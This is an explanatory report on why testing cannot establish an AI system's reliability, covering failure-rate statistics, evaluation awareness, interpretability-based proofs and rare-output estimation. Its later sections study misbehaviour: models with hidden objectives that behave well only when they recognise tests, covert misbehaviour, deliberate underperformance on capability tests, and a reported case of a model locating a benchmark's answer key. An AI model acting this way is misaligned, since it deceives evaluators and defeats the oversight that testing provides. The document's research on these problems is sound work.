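If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers with one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Fixing faults as testing reveals them improves reliability, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system whose programmers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less and less often. In some large systems, about a third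 of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This is the 3/n rule applied to miles instead of messages. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

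Some of the comparisons Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles of driving. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Their conclusion does not cover what the cars' later records on public roads can show. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, complains that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of the 1993 papers. Phil Koopman, whose message Ladkin was answering, calls Kalra and Paddock's paper dated because others have since found further limits to what such a calculation can show about safety.

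The problem is less severe for language models because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an aircraft's control system. Testing time also depends on how often the system is used. In one of their calculations, a system that receives ten inputs a second in service needs more than a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs only 1.32 years if testers can feed it ten a second. A hospital's drafting tool is used at a rate between these two.

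Butler and Finelli note that testers have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. A model could draft three million replies quickly, but clinicians would need 25 years of working time to read them. A developer can have another model read the replies, but then the result depends on how well that model recognises failures.

### How earlier evidence reduces the testing needed

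Testers rarely start from complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines beliefs held before a test with the test's results. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, they give the chance that it runs for another t hours as

R = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b represent the observer's earlier beliefs. For an observer who knows almost nothing beforehand, a is 1 and b is 0, so R = t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, that observer should give even odds on another 1,000.

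If a stays at 1 and b is larger, the observer should give even odds that the system will run another b + t₀ hours without failure. In this simple case, b has the same effect as failure-free hours already completed. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a system that needs even odds of lasting a million hours but can be tested for only a thousand. The testers would have to start with b at 999,000 hours, which means they would already have to be almost convinced that the system was reliable enough.

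For more modest claims, a credit can save a lot of testing. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 clean drafts from the previous version of its model and counts each as a fifth of a test of the new version. It starts with the equivalent of 2,000 clean tests and needs only 1,000 more to reach the 0.1% limit. But the choice of a fifth is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and a new model may differ from the last one in ways that its name doesn't indicate.

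A developer's good record is weaker evidence that its next product will be reliable than one might expect. If a method has produced a reliable product in all n of its previous uses, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the probability that the next product will also be reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product will be unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini find that a good record combined with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

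Another way around the limits of testing is to have one system check another. Suppose a model omits an urgent warning in one message in a thousand, and a second model overlooks one omission in a thousand. Multiplying these rates to conclude that the pair lets through only one omission per million messages is valid only if the two models fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers never copy one another, because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

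Two language models that learned from much of the same text are at least as likely to share weaknesses. The hospital would have to measure how often both fail together, which again takes about three million tests if the rate is near one in a million.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from a test with no failures if they measure how close each input came to causing one. A language model usually picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same message may get a good reply on one run and a bad one on the next. Each message therefore has its own probability of failure. With grey-box access to the model's word probabilities, testers can calculate the probability of a particular bad reply by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. They can do this even if the reply would appear only once in 100 million runs.

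Testers can then use the riskiest messages in a sample to extrapolate to rarer ones. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 messages, one in 10 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁸, one in 100 above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 above 10⁻⁴. Each time the messages become ten times rarer, the risk grows a hundredfold. If this continues, one message in 10,000 will have a failure probability above 1%, and one in 100,000 will cause a failure nearly every time. A service with 100 million uses a day would receive about 1,000 of these worst messages daily, although the sample probably contained none.

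The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the tail. If the risk beyond the sample grows thirtyfold at each step instead of a hundredfold, only about one message in 500,000 will cause a failure nearly every time, and the forecast of 1,000 a day will be five times too high.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a real program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the probabilities and extended it until it met an aviation requirement, at 23 repairs. Finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. The line is already wrong by a factor of seven at the third repair, and the extension covers a further fall by a factor of more than a hundred billion. Butler and Finelli meant the exercise to show that the approach is impractical even if the line is right. They add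 that a method that predicts well at moderate failure rates may predict badly at very low ones, and that no feasible experiment would reveal the error.

Developers of language models usually need to extrapolate much less far, and they can check part of that extrapolation, for example by making a forecast from 1,000 inputs and comparing it with what happens on 100,000. A good match supports forecasts at about that scale. It does not rule out a failure with a separate cause, such as a rare phrase that triggers behaviour unrelated to any of the near misses in the sample.

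### Average accuracy and consistency

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching records, filling in a form and sending a message. Benchmarks often report an agent's average accuracy, but agents with the same average can differ greatly in how dependable they are. For example, agents A and B might both score 80% on a set of 100 tasks, where A completes the same 80 tasks every time and never the other 20, while B has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt.

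| Measure, averaged over the tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on a single attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds on all of five attempts | 80% | 33% |
| Succeeds on at least one of five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |

If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i, average accuracy is the mean of the pᵢ, and the average chance of succeeding on all k runs of a task is the mean of the pᵢᵏ. A tester who runs each task only once cannot distinguish two agents that have the same average accuracy but differ in consistency. Repeated runs reveal the difference, but they don't add tasks to the sample. Running 100 tasks ten times each gives a better estimate of performance on those tasks than running each once, but it does little to improve the estimate for the next task a user will bring.

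Which agent is better depends on the work. A hospital could learn which tasks Agent A cannot do and keep those for its staff. Agent B is better when someone can check each result and easily try again, as with a computer program that either passes its tests or doesn't. Agent B would be a poor choice for sending prescriptions, where one bad attempt can do harm.

Small error rates matter more on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks, if its errors are independent and it never repairs them. An agent that notices and repairs some of its mistakes will do better.

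Consistency also does not prove accuracy, since an agent can give the same wrong answer every time. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, propose that people examine AI systems much as they examine each other, by asking for reasons, changing an assumption to see what follows, and looking for contradictions over a long exchange. They warn that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter. The reasons it gives may also not reliably reflect the computation that produced its answer.

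### Reliability as a reason to believe

People rely on many devices without knowing how they work. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) gives the example of heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually come to trust the device. According to reliabilism, a theory associated with Alvin Goldman, a process that tends to produce true beliefs justifies the beliefs it produces, even if the believer doesn't understand the process.

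Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted this theory to computer simulations, which involve far more steps than a person could ever check. In their version, **computational reliabilism**, scientists have good reason to believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Evidence of its reliability can come from four sources:

- verification (checking that the program solves its equations correctly) and validation (comparing its results with the real world);
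- robustness analysis, which looks for results that recur across very different models;
- the record of past successes and failures with similar methods;
- expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself.

Goldman's theory requires a process to be reliable, but it doesn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek do require scientists to give reasons for trusting a method of verification, and those reasons may rest on further methods. They leave open where this chain of methods ends.

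In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy isn't enough. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and that a person's face is not a good reason to call them a criminal.

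He therefore asks for indicators of reliability besides technical performance. The system should draw on established knowledge of its subject, and the relevant experts should have debated and tested its results. Computational reliabilism thus requires more than black-box testing. It requires evidence about the data, the design and the people involved, although nobody has to trace how a network reached an answer. Much of that evidence is unavailable to someone who can only query the system.

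Shen makes a more direct case for testing. He describes trust in terms of a contract that specifies the inputs a system will receive, the tasks it must perform on them and what counts as success. Trustworthiness is the probability that the system will fulfil the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. Shen argues that interpretability isn't necessary, because anyone who can run the model at will can try it on those inputs and measure the result. He argues that it isn't sufficient either, because people who read a complex program without running it often misjudge what it will do. He also cites results in logic showing that nobody can answer certain questions about the behaviour of some programs without running them.

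The argument from logic has limited force here, because the results Shen mentions concern programs in general, whereas a standard language model computes each word in a fixed number of steps. His stronger point is the practical one that few engineers would put a complicated program into service after only reading it. He accepts that inspection alone can be enough when the model and the contract are both simple.

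Shen's claim that testing is sufficient follows almost directly from his definitions. If trust concerns only behaviour on certain inputs, trying those inputs must be enough, provided the testers can obtain them. Shen accepts that often they cannot. They may have no samples from real use before release, or the contract may be vague. They then have to infer the system's behaviour from substitute inputs, and he grants that interpretability can help with this. In one of his examples, researchers found that an image classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. They could then predict that it would go wrong on pictures of spoons without sauce, even if their test set contained no such pictures.

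### Reliable over which range of use

Both positions depend on which uses a claim of reliability covers. Shen specifies these uses in the contract. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, which leaves open what counts as similar. This is the generality problem for reliabilism. The process that produces a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and it may be reliable under one description but unreliable under another.

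Durán recognises that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He credits it with success in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of Watson's recommendations matched or came close to local clinicians' judgement. Shen describes a similar mistake with early medical models, whose developers tested them on data from one hospital and concluded that they would work at another.

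The same problem arises inside a single hospital. Suppose that 2% of its messages call for an urgent warning. A run of 3,000 messages without a failure then includes only about 60 in which the model could have omitted the warning. The 0.1% limit applies to messages in general. The limit for urgent messages, which matters more to a patient with chest pain, is about 5%, so the hospital cannot rule out that the model omits the warning for one urgent patient in twenty.

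The hospital can deal with this by testing important groups of messages separately. To reach a limit of 0.1% for each of ten groups, it would need 30,000 tests in all without a failure. It can do this without knowing the mechanism, as long as it knows which groups to choose and can find enough messages from each. Some patients will belong to groups too small to test this way, such as Spanish speakers who take a particular drug after a transplant. The hospital then has to judge which group's results apply to them, and it cannot do so from the failure counts alone.

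## Why passing tests may not rule out hidden behaviour

The 3/n rule assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two drafting models. Model A always writes the most helpful reply it can. Model B has a hidden objective to promote one company's medicines, but it does this only when nothing in its input suggests a test. If all 3,000 of the hospital's test messages contain some sign that they are tests, both models will write good drafts every time, and the hospital will have no reason to prefer either.

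### The argument from identical outputs

Suppose that for every test input x, the two models give each possible reply y with the same probability, so that P(y | x, A) = P(y | x, B). A test record is a list of inputs and replies. If the testers choose their inputs in the same way for both models, any given record is equally probable whichever model produced it. Bayes' theorem gives the odds after testing:

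P(B | record) / P(A | record) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(record | B) / P(record | A)]

The last fraction is 1, so the tests do not change the odds, and more tests of the same kind would not either.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this for conversations, where each input can depend on earlier replies. The proof assumes that testers see a finite set of conversations, that models can respond to cues that accompany testing, and that two possible models behave alike in every tested conversation but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no method that uses only the test outputs can tell those two models apart better than guessing. Santos-Grueiro presents this as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility. It depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair exists, and the theorem does not show how often training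 produces a model with hidden behaviour.

Santos-Grueiro also made such a model by giving Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, ordinary further training. The model complied perfectly when its input openly signalled an evaluation, and less reliably when the signal was only implicit. This shows that people can build such a model on purpose, but not that one would arise by accident.

Averaging can hide the same kind of difference even when testers have seen it. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that always behaves well in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, and another that behaves well half the time in both. If half the runs take place in each setting, both models score 50%. They therefore propose reporting the difference between the scores in the two settings, which is 100 percentage points for the first model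 and zero for the second. This works only if testers can observe ordinary use or imitate it closely.

### Concealment and distribution shift

A model can do worse in use than in tests because of ordinary distribution shift, without concealing anything. The drafting model that failed more often on Spanish messages is an example.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the difference with agents that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround a bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts the agents meet in use. A robust agent avoids the lava either way. A fragile agent finds its way by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A strategic agent has the goal of taking the shortest route, but it takes the safe path where guardrails are plentiful, as they are in tests, and a risky short cut elsewhere. All three agents cross safely in every test.

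Testers could expose the fragile agent by varying the layouts, just as a hospital can add Spanish messages. Removing the guardrails would also expose the strategic agent, but only because it uses them as its cue. If it relied on some other sign of a test, it could keep behaving well however much the testers varied the layouts, as long as that sign remained. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that distribution shift involves different inputs, whereas a model that recognises tests may treat the same task differently depending on the setting.

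### What a clean record does to the odds

In practice a hospital does not know what kind of model it has, and some models with hidden objectives will give themselves away. Suppose that 10% of models like the one it is considering have a hidden objective, and that 80% of those behave well under any number of tests. Testing eventually exposes the other 20%, and sound models always pass. Out of 1,000 models, 80 with hidden objectives and 900 sound ones will pass, so the probability that a model with a clean record has a hidden objective is 80/980, or about 8%. In general it is

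ps / (ps + 1 − p)

where p is the probability before testing and s is the share of models with hidden objectives that pass every test.

Suppose the hospital can also get an internal check that examines the model's activations. The check misses 5% of models with hidden objectives and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound ones. If its misses are unrelated to which models pass the tests, it will clear only 4 of the 80.

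| Evidence | Models with hidden objectives remaining | Sound models remaining | Probability of a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Clean tests, however many | 80 | 900 | 8.2% |
| Clean tests and an independent internal check | 4 | 891 | 0.4% |
| Clean tests and a check that misses the same models | 80 | 891 | 8.2% |

The check is therefore valuable only if it catches models that the tests miss. Researchers might measure the 5% miss rate on models whose objectives are easy to find, then discover that the check misses every model that conceals its objective well. If it missed half of the 80 models, the probability would be 4.3%.

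These figures are invented, but the check resembles one that Seth and Sankarapu cite, in which probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Those rates were measured on single responses in prepared scenarios and may not hold for whole models.

Nobody has a good estimate of the 10% either. If only one model in 1,000 had a hidden objective, the probability that a model had one after passing the tests would be 0.08%, and a hospital might reasonably rely on the tests alone. The argument matters most to people who already think hidden objectives are fairly likely, or who are considering a system that could do enormous harm.

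### How well models recognise tests

The 80% figure is plausible only if models can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model only needs to respond to some cue that accompanies tests, so the term does not imply consciousness.

Needham and colleagues (2025) showed language models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored the models by **AUC**, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. According to *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, against 0.92 for humans.

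In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer tests and models. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured performance. A transcript's rating was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones, with OpenAI's rising from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the transcripts and questions had changed.

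Li and colleagues chose AUC because a question that mentions tests may lead a model to answer "test" more often. If this raises every rating equally, the ranking of the transcripts and the AUC stay the same, but if it raises the ratings of ambiguous real conversations most, the AUC will be inaccurate.

The models may be partly detecting style. In a separate comparison of real conversations, every judge rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble what any one company's users send.

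Sorting transcripts on request is easier than noticing a test in the middle of a task. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests unprompted. This assumes that the model answers their questions honestly, which they did not check.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that leading models in its test environments extremely rarely mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. It adds that models probably sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning.

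Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models write with what their activations contain. They derived a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, this direction distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the benchmark questions showed no sign that the model was aware of being evaluated, and scores along the direction hardly predicted which replies did (the correlation stayed below 0.19). The direction may also partly reflect differences in topic and style between benchmark questions and ordinary conversations.

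Anthropic has found a similar gap in its own models. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it used an interpretability tool and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In a separate alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being in an evaluation in roughly 9% of transcripts.

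### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To check whether recognition affects behaviour, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited models' written reasoning. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the models covertly misbehaved more often when the experimenters suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced it. Training against such misbehaviour had also made the models more aware of their situation, so they may have appeared to improve partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

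Other experiments have found smaller or less consistent effects of test awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered test awareness inside several models and found that the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in size and even in direction. Recognising a test can make a model behave worse, for instance if it assumes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

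Even an uncertain effect of test recognition can undermine a safety claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, when the limit is 10%. If recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, well over the limit. The 20 points are hypothetical, but the problem has already affected real assessments. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in an evaluation so often that the results would have been unreliable.

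### Arvan's claim that no test can establish safety

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that people can put a language model in a practically unlimited number of situations, so any finite amount of evidence will fit infinitely many rules that the model might have learned. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity on 1 January 2026, and then lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules. The date has now passed, but the same argument works with a later one.

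Arvan concludes that safety tests can at best create an illusion of safety. He extends this to mechanistic interpretability, because inspectors also see a model in only a tiny fraction of possible situations. He would rely instead on the methods societies use with people, such as policing, incentives and deterrence.

His case against testing is stronger than his case against inspection. A network whose behaviour changes on a certain date must contain something that responds to the date. An inspector might find this before the date arrives, although nobody can yet search a large model thoroughly enough to be sure of this. His remedy, deterrence, also depends on the kind of inference he rejects, because it works only if people can predict from past behaviour how a model will respond to a threat.

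### Does the argument rule out all induction?

The same reasoning would undermine confidence in almost anything. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, applies it to gravity. Everything people have observed is consistent with gravity stopping next year or in any later year. People still expect it to continue, because the simplest explanation has worked well for them.

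The person who raised the example thinks that language models are different, because training can have complicated effects that nobody intended. That worry is reasonable, but it makes the case against trusting a model depend on what training tends to produce, rather than on how many rules would fit the evidence. An infinite number of alternatives can still have a very low total probability. If the first has a probability of 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on, halving each time, the total is only 1%.

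Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject a related argument that training is likely to produce scheming models because they could have a wide variety of goals, while a well-behaved model's goals must be benign. Counting possible outcomes is a poor way to predict what training produces. For example, the small network that learned modular addition could have kept memorising its examples in many different ways, but it learned a general method. This example does not show that hidden objectives are rare, because a model with a hidden objective could also perform well on new tasks.

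A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives the example of a processor's division circuit, which nobody could test on every pair of numbers. After a division fault led to a recall that cost Intel $475 million in 1994, the company turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a design meets its specification. People can therefore have good grounds for confidence about untested inputs. But Intel's engineers had the circuit's design to work from, and nobody has an equivalent for a large neural network. The example is a better answer to Arvan's despair than it is to his doubts about testing.

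### How far realistic tests can help

If models behave well because they recognise tests, testers can try to remove the cues that give the tests away. In the earlier calculation, if this cut the share of models with hidden objectives that pass every test from 80% to 20%, the final probability of a hidden objective would fall from 8.2% to 2.2%. Tests alone would match the independent internal check if that share fell to 4%.

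Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between the two settings, and I measures how much information the cues carry about which setting the model is in. If tests and real uses are equally common and a simple cue lets a model guess correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most about 0.1. A model that never misbehaves in tests could then misbehave in at most about 10% of real uses. If it could guess correctly only 51% of the time, the limit would be 2%. That is still far too high for a hospital that wants fewer than one failure in 1,000, so tests alone could give that assurance only if they were almost indistinguishable from real use.

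The hospital can test a drafting tool under conditions close to real use by running the model on copies of live messages, through the software it would use in service, and having clinicians check the drafts before anyone sends them. Developers can also reuse real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. However, these conversations can keep traces of the original model. Li and colleagues found that its style still influenced ratings after they had replaced as many as nine messages.

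A model also has difficulty concealing misbehaviour if it sometimes fails to recognise a test. A model that recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves visibly in the rest has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 3,000 independent tests. To pass them all reliably, it would have to behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, which would also limit the harm it did in ordinary use.

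But a model could do great harm by misbehaving just once, on a rare occasion when the stakes are high. Realistic tests do not help if the misbehaviour is triggered by something that no test contains, such as a future date. Testers also cannot safely reproduce every situation that matters. Arvan points out that no safety test has examined a model with real control of critical infrastructure, and a simulation may contain cues that distinguish it from the real thing.

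### Competence and good intent

Tests are much better evidence of a model's competence than of its good intent, because a model can refrain from misbehaving during a test but cannot write a correct proof or a sound summary without some way of producing one. Vishwarupe and colleagues hold that when a model recognises a test, the results still support claims about what it can do under the conditions observed, but give weaker support to claims about how often it will do so elsewhere.

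Even so, a high score may reflect a different skill from the one the testers meant to measure. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking the web research test BrowseComp, inferred which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. The model was clearly capable, but its answer did not fairly measure its ability to research the question.

Low scores are less informative, because a model can perform below its ability. Konrad and colleagues cite experiments by van der Weij and colleagues in which language models, after suitable prompting or training, selectively underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot help with a dangerous task therefore faces much the same difficulty as one who wants to show that it has no hidden objective, because in both cases the model could produce the reassuring result by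 holding back.

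## What knowledge of the mechanism could guarantee

A hospital can't test a model on every message, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. Knowing how the model works might help with both problems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out this hope in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wants a "brain scan" for AI models that has a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI scan, to diagnose a fault, treat it and scan again. Amodei considers outward behaviour unreliable evidence of deceit, and compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. He said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years.

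A scan that finds most of a model's problems would be valuable, but it would not show that the model has none. Amodei also hopes for more, suggesting that people who could see inside models might be able to block every jailbreak (an input that tricks a model into breaking its rules) and limit the errors a model can make. Both require knowing how the model will treat inputs that nobody has tried.

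### What an explanation would have to include

Suppose researchers have partly explained how a drafting model decides whether to include an urgent warning. On a given message, the parts they understand favour including it by m points, and the parts they don't understand can change this lead by at most e points. The model will include the warning whenever m is greater than e. If the smallest m on any urgent message is 3 and the largest e is 2, the model will never leave the warning out. If the largest e were 4, the researchers could not guarantee this, even if the model never actually left the warning out.

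The usual measures of a good explanation are averages over a sample of inputs. They do not limit what the unexplained part could do on a rare input, so they do not supply e.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) obtained guarantees of this kind for very small networks. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to give the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

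There are only 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run each network on all of them. This proves the exact accuracy without any knowledge of the mechanism, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

They then worked out how the networks find the largest number. A network's attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, and the network copies the numbers it attends to. Given 10, 20, 30 and 31, it puts about 77% of its attention on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30, so it outputs 31. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

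This knowledge let the researchers check far fewer cases. They proved that a network of this type must get a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers. For example, to cover 5, 20, 40, 12, they could check sequences such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 20, 20, 40, 12. This shorter proof took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

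To shorten the proof further, they replaced parts of the network with simple approximations and assumed that whatever the approximations left out would do as much damage as possible.

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Approximate, and assume the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
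| The same, without a refinement that separates averages from variation | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one minor part of the network more crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks were equally accurate throughout, and only the accuracy that the researchers could prove changed. The proven accuracy in the last row is lower than the 1.6% that guessing would achieve, although the part in question has almost no effect on the networks' answers.

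Guarantees weaken quickly because worst-case errors compound. If each of ten layers could at worst double the error it receives, a proof has to allow for a 1,024-fold increase, even if the errors nearly always cancel out. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key obstacle to proofs for larger networks. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors in a network stay small.

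They also found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. A good explanation should lead to a short proof and a guarantee close to the network's true accuracy. Grading explanations may be the more practical use for now, since a proof can expose a poor explanation even when its guarantee is too weak to rely on.

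A guaranteed accuracy also applies only to a stated range of inputs. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the possible sequences unproven, and a user whose inputs were all among them would have no assurance. But if no input is more than c times as common in use as it was in the stated range, the failure rate can rise at most c-fold. If c is 1,000, for example, a model that failed on one input in a million would fail on at most one in a thousand. To use this bound, developers need to know failure rates that are far too low for ordinary tests to measure.

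### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton looked for ways to estimate such rates without a proof in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. For each combination, they picked 256 target words or word fragments that the model would output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target even once.

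They tried two kinds of method. In **importance sampling**, testers deliberately choose inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then correct for having done so:

P(failure) = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if the model fails on x, otherwise 0]

Here p(x) is the normal probability of input x, q(x) is its probability under the testers' selection, and the average is over the inputs they selected. Suppose a certain word appears in one message in a million, and the testers put it in half of theirs. Each failure on a message with the word then counts as 0.000002 of a failure. If 5% of the testers' messages contain the word and cause a failure, and no other messages cause failures, the estimated failure rate is one in ten million.

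Wu and Hilton selected inputs in two ways. One method scored each word separately by how much it favoured the target output. The other changed one word at a time, so it could also find combinations of words that together favoured that output. Both methods need white-box access because they use gradients, but neither requires anyone to understand the network. They are essentially automated red-teaming with a correction for how unusual the inputs are.

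In **activation extrapolation**, researchers record the activations from ordinary inputs and estimate how often more extreme activations would produce the target, without having to find an input that does so. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include very rare events. But the method assumes that the two parts are independent, and they may not be, even though they are uncorrelated. A simpler version fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

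Importance sampling gave the best estimates, with separate scoring of words working better on the smaller models and searching for combinations working better on the larger ones. Splitting and recombining activations came next, and the bell curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every target. In this comparison, finding the dangerous inputs was more useful than modelling what happens inside the network.

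Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods, because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone who knows how the function behaves can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of the chosen one as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Testers would face a similar search if a model misbehaved only when it saw a secret password.

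### Later work on rare outputs

The 2024 ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their score is undefined when a method estimates a rate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would know the true rates in practice. They designed a score that allows estimates of zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

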